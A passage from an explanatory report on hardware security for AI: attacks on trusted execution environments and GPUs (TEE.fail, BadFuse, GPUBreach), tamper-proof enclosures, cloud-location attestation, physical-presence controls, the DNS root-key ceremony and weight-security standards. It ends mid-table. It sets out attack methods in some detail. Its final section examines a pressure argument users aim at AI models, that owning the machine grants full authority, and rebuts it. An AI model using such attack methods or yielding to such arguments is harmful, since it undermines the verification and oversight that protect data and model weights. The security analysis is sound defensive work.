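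Reading a secret from the silicon is harder still. A laboratory would have to remove the chip's packaging and examine or probe its circuits, and a mistake could destroy both the chip and the secret. Repeating this for every chip could deter a smuggler with thousands of GPUs, but a state that needed only one accepted key to obtain a valuable model might consider it worth the effort.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

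Intel and AMD do not dispute the results of the 2025 memory attacks, but say that physical attacks fall outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

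Intel had already stated this exclusion in a 2021 paper on server SGX, and it is reasonable for many customers. Suppose a developer rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about remote hackers, other tenants and a rogue administrator working from another city. None of these attackers can fit an interposer. If the cloud company guards its buildings and supervises its technicians, the TEE provides the protection the developer paid for.

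The exclusion leaves very little protection when the host is the one suspected of cheating. For example, a government may want proof that a foreign company runs only an approved model on its servers. That company owns the building, employs the technicians and has the administrator passwords, so it has everything TEE.fail requires, and its reports would be little more trustworthy than its own assurances. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere. These networks use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the operators, but the chip makers rely on the operators for physical security.

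Schneier objects to excluding physical attacks, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how people understand the products. KU Leuven describes the technology as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. That description is accurate for what the provider can do through software, but a customer could easily think it covers the provider's technicians too.

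Intel leaves part of the problem to customers, saying they should understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. That is fair advice, but standard attestation reports do not contain this information.

Fixes for existing processors are limited. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption by updating microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks such as Battering RAM that redirect addresses. The mode can detect altered or moved data, but not an interposer that only records traffic. Sakurai considers a robust hardware fix in 2026 unrealistic.

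AMD has sometimes released fixes for attacks that it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. In December 2025, the company released firmware updates for several EPYC server processors as an extra layer of defence. AMD probably treated this attack differently because firmware could fix the problem, unlike deterministic encryption.

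### Attacks that need no physical access

An attack that works entirely through software also falls within the threat model. In 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of an AMD EPYC processor without opening the server. They needed full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. An administrator can replace the firmware over a network through the baseboard management controller, and confidential computing is supposed to withstand such an administrator.

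The root secret is a 256-bit number that AMD stores in each processor's fuses, tiny switches that can change permanently from 0 to 1. The processor derives its attestation key by hashing this number repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value that has been hashed fewer times. In a simplified example where the highest version number is 255, firmware version 5 gets the secret after 250 hashes and version 6 gets it after 249. Version 6 can compute version 5's value by hashing its own once more. Because hashes can't be reversed, an attacker who takes over old firmware should be unable to sign reports as if the machine ran new firmware. But anyone with the root secret can derive the keys for every version.

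Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor, a step they call MilanLaunchy. On EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, AMD's signature covers certain old firmware in its encrypted form but not the decrypted instructions. The researchers changed the decryption key so that correctly signed firmware decrypted to an instruction they chose, which sent the processor to code they had already placed in memory.

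The second step, BadFuse, reads the secret from the fuses. The processor blocks software from reading the fuses after start-up but not from writing to them. The researchers set one bit to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether its attestation key had changed. If it had, the bit was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole secret. It also leaves every bit of the chip's own secret set to 1, but the attacker has recorded the original and can sign reports with it. A second method avoids overwriting the secret by writing the attacker's own public key into other fuses, so that the processor accepts the attacker's firmware as the newest possible version.

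AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that the first step is impossible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 (2021) onwards. Shen and Qin answer that an attacker can reinstall older firmware, because nothing in a Milan processor prevents the downgrade. Before BadFuse, this mattered little to someone checking the machine remotely, because old firmware could not sign as a newer version. An attacker with the root secret can claim any version, even one that AMD has not released. When the researchers reported BadFuse, AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability already disclosed, but it did not address the downgrade.

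The full attack applies to Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. A cautious checker could refuse all reports from Milan processors, but this would exclude honest owners of older servers.

GPU memory has a different weakness, called Rowhammer. The memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program running on a GPU could use this to take over the computer, without special permissions or physical access.

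Lin and colleagues targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attacking program places one of its own page-table entries where it can flip a bit. The flipped bit points the entry at another page table, which the program can then edit to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. In tests, the researchers read a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys. They also cut the accuracy of image and other machine-learning models from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in a mathematical library. They then corrupted data that the GPU's driver on the main processor relies on, and gained full control of the operating system, even with the standard hardware barrier between devices and main memory switched on.

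Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000 with error correction switched off. Some cloud companies rent out this workstation GPU, and two providers they checked left error correction off by default. Error correction repairs some flipped bits, but on GPUs with this kind of memory it can slow programs by up to 10% and use about 6% of the memory. Switching it on is a sensible precaution, though earlier Rowhammer attacks have flipped bits in main memory despite error correction.

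The largest AI models usually run on server GPUs with a different type of memory. When Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on that memory, but Nvidia has suggested in a security notice that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. The attack also did not test Nvidia's confidential mode, because the A6000 predates it. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its notice.

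## Can a machine be protected from the people who hold it?

Software updates cannot fix the deterministic memory encryption in existing processors, so protecting these machines from their holders means dealing with physical access. One approach is an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it or destroys the machine's secrets before an intruder can reach them. Another is to keep the machine in a building whose operator has no reason to attack it.

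### Seals and hardware security modules

A tamper-evident seal is a sticker, lock or coating that is hard to remove and replace without leaving a mark. It does not stop a technician from fitting an interposer, but an inspector may notice the mark afterwards. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. They still think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, especially if cameras run all day.

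Seals help most against large-scale cheating, because a company that wanted to use thousands of chips for a forbidden training run would have to defeat thousands of seals. They help less against the theft of a model's weights, since a thief may need to open only one server, and finding the broken seal later does not undo the theft.

Banks and certificate authorities have long kept valuable keys in machines that their own staff can touch. They use hardware security modules, sealed devices that store keys and use them internally. A bank's computer can ask the module to sign something, but it never receives the key. The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Their physical requirements are roughly as follows:

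| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secret keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, immediate erasure of keys, and protection against fault injection |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public attack that had broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. The makers publish little about how their protections work, so few outsiders can test them. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but could not estimate the cost per device.

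### How an enclosure detects and answers an attack

A common way to detect an intruder is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the walls of the enclosure. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a drill that cuts a wire changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine.

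A physically unclonable function (PUF) can do part of this job without a battery. It turns measurements of an object's tiny manufacturing differences into a secret key. If the object is the enclosure, the device measures its own walls at start-up and uses the key to decrypt its stored secrets. Drilling through a wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. O'Gara and colleagues note that this protects the secrets even while the device is switched off. But calculating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors. The key also has to pass through the chip's wires and registers, where a skilled attacker might read it.

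The right response to an intrusion depends on what the enclosure is for. If the aim is to protect weights or a signing key, the device can erase them. But someone who only wants the chip's computing power may not need those secrets. To enforce a promise about how the owner will use a chip in future, the device has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the safeguards. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

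- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing accelerators.
- A manufacturer could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that become permanently connected under a high voltage, and design the chip to stop working if they change. This works only for new chips.
- A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, and burn the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

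### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure, a design it calls a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The guarantee processor monitors the chip's work and signs statements about it, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. In one version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the owner cannot use the chip without it.

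Petrie and Aarne sketch how these processors could count the operations in a training run that uses many accelerators. Each processor would keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and attach these counts to anything it sends. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With separate counts, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. An owner might still try to hide earlier work by passing it off as outside data, so the processors would also have to log or delay any data from outside.

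The owner must not be able to replace the rules. A guarantee processor would therefore accept new firmware only if enough members of a fixed group, such as three out of five governments, had signed it. It could also stop the accelerator if the owner went three months without installing an update.

This brings back the dispute over kill switches. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But if the accelerator needs regular updates to keep running, the group that signs them could halt it by refusing. Petrie and Aarne suggest allowing a slower mode that nobody can revoke. The drawback is that nobody could fix a security flaw in this mode without the owner's cooperation.

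### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An accelerator is harder to enclose than a device that stores a bank's cryptographic keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast connections between chips as obstacles, because both need a path through the enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a tamper-sensing layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could be cooled by air flowing through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or by a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

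Data that leaves the enclosure also needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power. If the GPU's memory were outside the enclosure, encrypting the traffic between the GPU and its memory would take about 11%.

Repairs are another problem, because a sealed enclosure would be safer if it were never reopened. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about a 28% chance of losing at least one GPU each year, and about an 80% chance over five years. Operators could include spare GPUs and leave the failed ones in place. Leaving failed GPUs in place is easier where GPUs connect through central switches than in a grid like the one Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failure also disrupts the routes between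 the others.

A device that destroys hardware must also have a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose an enclosure has 20 sensors, each of which gives a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average, and any one of them can trigger destruction. About 0.2% of enclosures would then destroy their contents by mistake each year. A fleet of 100,000 enclosures with eight accelerators each would lose the contents of about 200 enclosures, or 1,600 accelerators, every year.

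The designer could require two sensors to trip before the machine responds, which would prevent nearly all of these accidents if the sensors fail independently. A cooling failure could still set off several at once. More seriously, an intruder who evaded all but one sensor would succeed. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting each sensor trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker has no single point to target. This catches more intruders but causes more false alarms. Erasing keys by mistake is less serious than destroying a chip, because the manufacturer could inspect the machine and install new keys.

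### How long would it take?

Estimates vary with how deeply engineers build the protection into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne give separate estimates for several parts of the work:

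| Task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Adapt tamper-evident enclosures to AI data centres | 2–10 person-years of work, with deployment in 1–3 years |
| Design an open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years of work |
| Add protection to all leading chip designs | 1–4 years |
| Wait for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development | A further 2.7–3.9 years |

The last two rows add up to 3.7–7.9 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but by their estimate, chips with built-in protection would not have displaced the others until late 2028 at the earliest, even if manufacturers had started in April 2025. Retrofitting could be faster, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) still listed designing and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem.

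Larger enclosures are generally quicker to develop because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that, at the extreme, the enclosure could be a whole data centre. Guards and locks would then replace the mesh, but a remote customer would need evidence that the machine is inside.

### Proof of Cloud, step by step

Rezabek and colleagues designed Proof of Cloud to provide this evidence. Suppose a genomics company promises to process its customers' data only in a large cloud provider's data centre. It could secretly run its confidential virtual machine on a server in its own office, where it could fit an interposer. Intel's attestation would still be valid. If customers also asked for a report from a TPM in the cloud, the company could rent a cloud server and forward that server's report, which would be genuine but come from a different machine than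 the Intel attestation.

Proof of Cloud links the two reports. In its stronger version, the company rents a whole physical server in the cloud and installs its own hypervisor:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the server's physical TPM, which identifies the TPM as part of its fleet.
2. When the server starts, an Intel security feature measures the hypervisor and related software, and records the results in the physical TPM.
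3. That software includes a virtual TPM, a program that gives the virtual machine its own TPM functions. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements. The physical TPM then signs a hash of the public key, which links the key to the provider's certificate.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its own attestation report, which the processor's quoting enclave signs.
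5. The customer sends a nonce and receives both reports. The customer checks the signatures, certificates and nonce, confirms that both reports refer to the same key, and compares the start-up measurements in the two reports.

The measurements alone cannot identify a server, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the TPM. The shared key and matching measurements are then evidence that the processor is in the same chassis as the TPM.

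A company that rents only a virtual machine can get a weaker version of this protection. The provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the company depends more on the provider's honesty.

### What Rezabek and colleagues proved and built

Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that the protocol works against an attacker who controls all of the host's software. They define an ideal TEE that can truthfully prove it is in the cloud, then show that no observer could distinguish it from an ordinary TEE that uses their protocol. So if a customer accepts the two reports, the virtual machine and the virtual TPM must be on the same physical machine. The proof assumes that the provider issues correct certificates, that nobody tampers with the hardware, and that nobody can forge its signatures.

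The assumption about signatures is a serious limitation, because the TEE.fail attack made it possible to forge Intel's signatures. An attacker with a key stolen from an office server could rent a genuine cloud server, run the approved software there and collect its TPM report. The attacker could then forge an Intel report containing the hash of the cloud server's key and the expected measurements. Every check in step 5 would apparently succeed.

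The customer could detect this by checking the processor's unique identifier against a list of the provider's processors, since Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the office server's processor. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel's reports include an identifier and that providers could publish such lists, but their description of the final check does not include this comparison.

They built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they examined that supported both versions with Intel TDX. They timed each part of the protocol separately, 500 times. On average, a report from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, Intel's attestation on Google Cloud 0.05 seconds, and comparing the measurements 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. But Intel's attestation took about 1.1 seconds on a local physical server, so the stronger version may take closer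 to two seconds, which is still acceptable for a check at the start of a session.

The protocol does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers for software that loads after launch. It also links a TPM to the main processor, not to a GPU.

### TEE Anchor

Sakurai proposes a simpler approach called TEE Anchor, in which the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of the machine's processor. The customer checks the processor's attestation as usual, then confirms that the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. An attestation forged with a key stolen from an office server would fail this check, because the organisation has not signed a certificate for that server's processor.

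| | Proof of Cloud | TEE Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine? | The cloud provider | Any organisation that manages machines |
| What does the certificate identify? | The server's TPM | The processor |
| Does it check the host's software? | Yes, in the stronger version | No |
| Does it detect a report forged with an outside machine's stolen key? | Apparently only if the customer also checks a list of processors | Yes |
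| Added time | About half a second | About 5 milliseconds |

Sakurai's prototype works with Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and an emulated version of Arm's equivalent. It is simple, which makes it easier to adopt, but a provider could endorse a machine and then run a malicious hypervisor on it. The stronger version of Proof of Cloud would detect a change to the hypervisor the next time the machine started.

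Several related schemes differ in who vouches for the machine. Intel has a system in which owners endorse machines with Intel processors. AMD gives registered cloud providers signing keys, which show that a report came from their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the protocol, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members may visit a machine, and a majority must approve each new entry. This costs more than a certificate from one organisation, but customers do not have to rely on a single organisation.

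If an employee removes a server from the building, its processor keeps the same identifier, and its certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it. TEE Anchor lets the organisation revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker, but someone first has to notice that the server is missing. A timing-based location check could help if the thief has taken the server far enough away.

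### Would a provider attack its own machines?

Both systems assume that the organisation guarding the machine will not attack it. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument can be written as a condition:

chance of discovery × loss if discovered > gain from the attack

A large provider has a lot to lose from exposure, but the chance of discovery may be small. Researchers at KU Leuven warned that their memory attack leaves no trace. If exposure would cost a provider $50 billion in lost business and the chance of it is 1%, the expected loss is $500 million. That is probably enough to protect an ordinary company's records, but the weights of a leading AI model could be worth more to a competitor, and some cloud providers, including Google, develop competing models. The risk of exposure is therefore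 a stronger safeguard for a genomics company's data than for a rival developer's weights.

A government could also change a provider's incentives by ordering it to copy a customer's data, forbidding it to tell anyone and punishing it for refusing. Secrecy would make discovery less likely, and customers might blame the provider less if they did find out. A certificate showing that a server belongs to a provider gives no protection against this, because the order would apply inside the guarded building. The certificate could even help a government choose a target, since a virtual TPM's certificate often reveals the cloud region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest performing the comparison inside the virtual machine and releasing only the result, which would hide the region from the customer but not from the provider.

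A dishonest employee may gain from an attack while the company bears most of the loss. The proof for Proof of Cloud covers insiders with administrative access but not physical tampering. TEE Anchor similarly makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security.

TEE.fail needed both physical and administrative access, so providers can make such attacks harder by ensuring that no employee has both. The stronger version of Proof of Cloud could also expose a modified operating system if the attackers had to restart the server to install it.

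Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could also vouch for machines outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. This would also help against dishonest employees in a cloud data centre, particularly if someone from outside the company inspected the enclosures.

### The case for a neutral host

The argument from reputation is weakest when the host is the party being examined. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to test secret software or model weights without revealing them. A publicly known testing program runs inside a TEE and examines the secret file. The TEE then signs a certificate that links the file's hash to the test results. A customer can later check that a server is running the file with that hash.

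If the developer hosts the test, it can physically attack its own server to extract the attestation key, then forge a certificate for a test that the model failed or never took. If an opponent of the developer hosts the test, it can use the same attack to steal the model. Imamura therefore recommends a host with no incentive to attack either side, and considers cloud providers natural candidates. A provider that competes with the developer or has invested in it would be a poor choice, even if its physical security is good.

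The neutral host would need only enough machines to run the tests, because customers can reuse the certificate wherever the developer deploys the same file. But the certificate does not show which file a deployed server is running. If the developer also owns that server, it can run a different model and forge the server's report to include the approved hash. When customers distrust the developer, the deployed server therefore also needs a neutral host, or an enclosure that the developer cannot defeat.

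Rival governments may not be able to agree on a neutral host. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so neither has to rely on the other's guards. Building them remains an open task, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

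## Why are some powers reserved for people at the machine?

Walls and guards keep outsiders away from a machine. Designers can also reserve some powers for the people inside, so that nobody can use them over a network. Some commands take effect only when someone presses a key at the machine or moves a part on its circuit board. The most sensitive commands may require several people to meet in a locked room.

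### The argument for physical presence

Suppose a thief steals the password of an administrator who looks after 10,000 servers. From another country, the thief can run a script that sends a destructive command to all of them within minutes. If the command requires someone to spend two minutes at each server, the attack would take one person about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. The thief would have to get past the guards for every shift, and staff might notice the thief in person or on camera.

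A button wired to a chip is also a separate channel from the software, so malware can control everything on the screen and still be unable to press the button.

Honest administrators would also need 42 shifts to reach every server. Requiring physical presence therefore suits operations that are rare and hard to undo, but is a poor fit for anything an organisation does every day.

### Prompts, switches and security keys

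Clearing a TPM, a computer's security chip, erases keys that the chip protects, which can make an encrypted disk unreadable. But an administrator who has lost the chip's password needs some way to reset it. Microsoft's *Trusted Execution Environment ACPI Profile* describes a procedure in which the operating system sends the firmware a request to clear the TPM at the next start-up, then restarts the machine. Before the operating system loads again, the firmware shows a prompt and clears the TPM only if someone at the machine confirms. Malware in the operating system can make the request but can't confirm it, because it isn't running when the prompt appears.

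Many server boards also have a jumper, a small removable connector that resets a forgotten firmware password or starts a recovery copy of the firmware. On some older Chromebooks, software could not overwrite the protected part of the firmware until someone opened the case and removed a screw. A jumper or screw changes an electrical circuit directly, so it does not depend on a program correctly judging where a keystroke came from.

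A security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer to log in to a website. The site sends a random one-time value, and the key signs it only after someone touches the key. A remote attacker who has the password still cannot log in without that touch.

### How the internet's root key is used

The most elaborate presence check in regular use protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that its answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from one key pair, the root key-signing key. Someone who stole the private key could help send people to fake websites.

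Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. PTI keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers are volunteers from separate organisations and have no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root zone's everyday records with a second key.

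IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what happens in the room. Together with the 2025 policy, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together. Neither may be there alone.
2. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the hardware security module. A different controller opens the safe that holds the officers' deposit boxes.
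3. Each officer opens a box with the administrator, because the lock needs both the officer's key and the administrator's. The box contains the officer's credentials in a tamper-evident bag.
4. Three officers insert their credentials into the module, one at a time. At least three must stay for as long as the module is active.
5. The team loads Verisign's signing request and checks it. A Verisign representative may read out the request's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the software can trace the request back to the previous one.
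6. The module signs the request. The team exports the result and deactivates the module.
7. The equipment and credentials go back into sealed bags and then into the safes before the participants leave.

The procedure requires at least nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three crypto officers and a system administrator. Security comes from the locked boxes and the number of people watching. The officers' PIN adds no protection, because the policy sets it to 11223344 for every smartcard and publishes it.

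This slow procedure is practical because the team needs it only about four times a year. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each quarter has nine slots of about ten days and that the team signs a set of keys for each slot in advance. Verisign can then run the root zone for three months without the key-signing key.

The ceremony on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, was held to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old security modules. It was scheduled to last four hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, the computer logs and footage from three audit cameras, so people who were not there can check what happened. PTI planned to start using a new root key in October, and the team produced four signing logs for different stages of the change: one for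 going ahead, one for staying at the current stage and two for backing out. Having all four ready probably avoids calling the officers back at short notice if something goes wrong.

Requiring people to attend also causes delays. PTI had planned to prepare a replacement key in 2020, but the volunteers could not travel during the pandemic. A timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, shows the same problem in 2021. One ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. Small deviations from the script are also common. A crypto officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* described a 2025 ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions.

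Emergency exceptions also weaken the three-officer rule. If the officers cannot attend and existing signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets the officers send their box keys to PTI. If there is no time for that, PTI's staff can drill the boxes open while being filmed. The people who control the building can therefore get the credentials without the officers, and everyone knows the PIN. The separate keys, cameras and witnesses make secret misuse difficult but not physically impossible.

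### Restricted rooms for model weights

AI developers face a similar problem with model weights, because a thief who copies them once can keep using them. The most detailed plan for guarding weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), aims at Security Level 5 (SL5), protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The plan is still an early version (0.1). It sets out ten families of controls and notes that some measures may eventually need government involvement.

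*Security Architecture*, a working part of the standard, would keep weights in protected areas called weight enclaves, each confined to a single facility. Connections out of an enclave would have a physical limit on how much data they can transmit. Staff who wanted to move more data than that to another enclave would have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

The limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 2-terabyte model described earlier in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 185 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 125,000 characters of English text every second. To steal the weights faster, a thief would have to enter the building and carry out a disk.

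The building would follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified information. The rules cover entry and signals that leak from equipment. Which ones the developer chooses depends on whether it wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage and "autonomy threats", which presumably means AI systems acting without permission.

SL5 is a goal rather than current practice. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the aim as giving US laboratories the option of reaching it within three years. The task force behind the standard has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

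Some laboratories already use parts of this approach. In May 2025 Anthropic announced new safeguards that included limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks to some rooms and kept some of its technology on offline computers.

Under two-party authorisation, two employees can approve a request from their own laptops, but an attacker who has taken over both laptops can approve it too. A two-person rule in a restricted room also lets each person see what the other is doing.

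Both arrangements guard against attackers who have help from someone allowed in the room, which locks cannot do. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways to steal weights, and bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job can all give an attacker that help. If one employee in a hundred is working for an attacker and the company pairs people at random, both members of a pair will be compromised only about once in 10,000 visits. The risk is much higher if an insider can choose a partner. The DNS operator reduces this risk by choosing crypto officers from separate organisations, which would be harder for a company protecting trade secrets.

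Weights are also used far more often than the root key. A serving program uses them for every token it generates, perhaps on thousands of machines, so nobody could hold a ceremony each time. A developer could still require people to be present for rarer operations, such as copying weights out of an enclave or changing which software may decrypt them. DNS operators likewise use Verisign's key for everyday work and keep the root key in a safe for rarer operations.

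### Who is at the keyboard?

A key press shows at most that someone is at the machine, not who they are or whether they have permission. A cleaner can confirm a prompt to clear a TPM as easily as the administrator can, and a thief can touch a stolen security key. Under login standards, a security key's signed reply records a touch separately from a successful PIN or fingerprint check. Even the right person may approve the wrong request. Most security keys have no screen to show what is being approved, so malware on a laptop could wait until the user expects to log in somewhere and then send the key a different request.

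The DNS operator checks identity and permission separately from presence. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires visitors to show government-issued identification and stay with an escort. Doors must lock if the power fails, and staff must treat a lost connection to the monitoring system as an intrusion. A TPM prompt on an ordinary server has none of these safeguards.

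Remote management can also defeat a presence check. A server's baseboard management controller usually offers a remote console, which sends the server's screen image over the network and passes the administrator's keystrokes to the server as if they came from a USB keyboard. The firmware may be unable to distinguish them from keystrokes typed at the machine. An administrator in another city, or an intruder or AI agent with the controller's password, can then answer a prompt meant for someone standing at the machine. A script could answer the prompts on all 10,000 servers, eliminating the 42 shifts of work.

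A flaw in the controller can let someone in without a password. In September 2019 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a group of flaws, named USBAnywhere, in the controllers on several generations of Supermicro servers. These controllers let an administrator attach a virtual USB device, such as a disk or keyboard, over the network. On some models, the controller did not properly clear an administrator's login after they disconnected, so the next person to connect could inherit their access without logging in. That person could then type commands or start the server from their own disk image. Eclypsium found more than 47,000 of these controllers reachable from the internet. Supermicro released updates, but the feature remains useful to administrators, and someone with a stolen password can still use it on an updated controller.

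Software designers have also relaxed the requirement on purpose. Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Physical Presence Interface Specification FAQ* (2007) describes the firmware's set-up screens as awkward for users, so the specification lets them start a request from the operating system. Some of these requests no longer need confirmation from a person at the machine, and a software library documented on pkg.go.dev has a separate code for them. Berger (2015), in *Support for TPM Physical Presence Interface*, added the interface to SeaBIOS, an open-source firmware, so that an administrator could change the TPM's state without using the firmware's menus. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, also supports the interface, although no one can be physically present at a virtual machine.

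A designer who must require a person at the machine should use a button or jumper wired to a circuit that the management controller cannot operate, though this would not show who used it.

### "This AI runs on my own computer, so it should do whatever I ask"

People sometimes make a similar argument to an AI model, claiming that physical possession of its machine gives them authority over what it does. The argument has some appeal, because people can usually do as they like with their own tools. But the conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

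- The AI runs on that computer.
- The speaker holds the computer.
- Holding it gives the speaker authority for this particular request.
- The effects stay on the computer.

The AI may be running somewhere other than the user's machine. An application on a laptop often just sends the user's words to a data centre and displays the reply. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from the system that results when someone integrates it with other components. A system can be partly local, for example when the weights are on the laptop but a search tool runs on a company's servers. The model usually cannot verify where it is running, because whoever controls the software and hardware it runs on can falsify what it observes about its machine.

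Even if a model runs locally, the person writing to it may not have physical access to the computer. Someone who runs a model on a home server may let ten friends use it over the internet, and any of them can type that the server is theirs. An agent may also read the same claim in an email or on a web page that a stranger wrote. The words are the same in every case, so they are not evidence of who has physical access.

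Physical possession of a computer also doesn't give someone authority over everything on it. A data-centre technician may be allowed to work on only the faulty part. An accountant may own a laptop and still owe clients confidentiality about the tax records on it. An employee may be allowed to use the company's payroll program but not to change their own salary. Whether a request should be allowed depends on whose interests it affects and who has the right to decide about them.

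The effects may not stay on the computer either. A fraudulent email harms its recipient even if a laptop with no internet connection produced the text and someone copied it by hand. The same is true of instructions for making a weapon. An agent with saved passwords or a network connection can affect other people's machines more directly.

The following requests show how much owning the hardware can settle. In each case, the speaker actually owns the laptop that the model runs on.

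| Request | Does owning the laptop settle it? |
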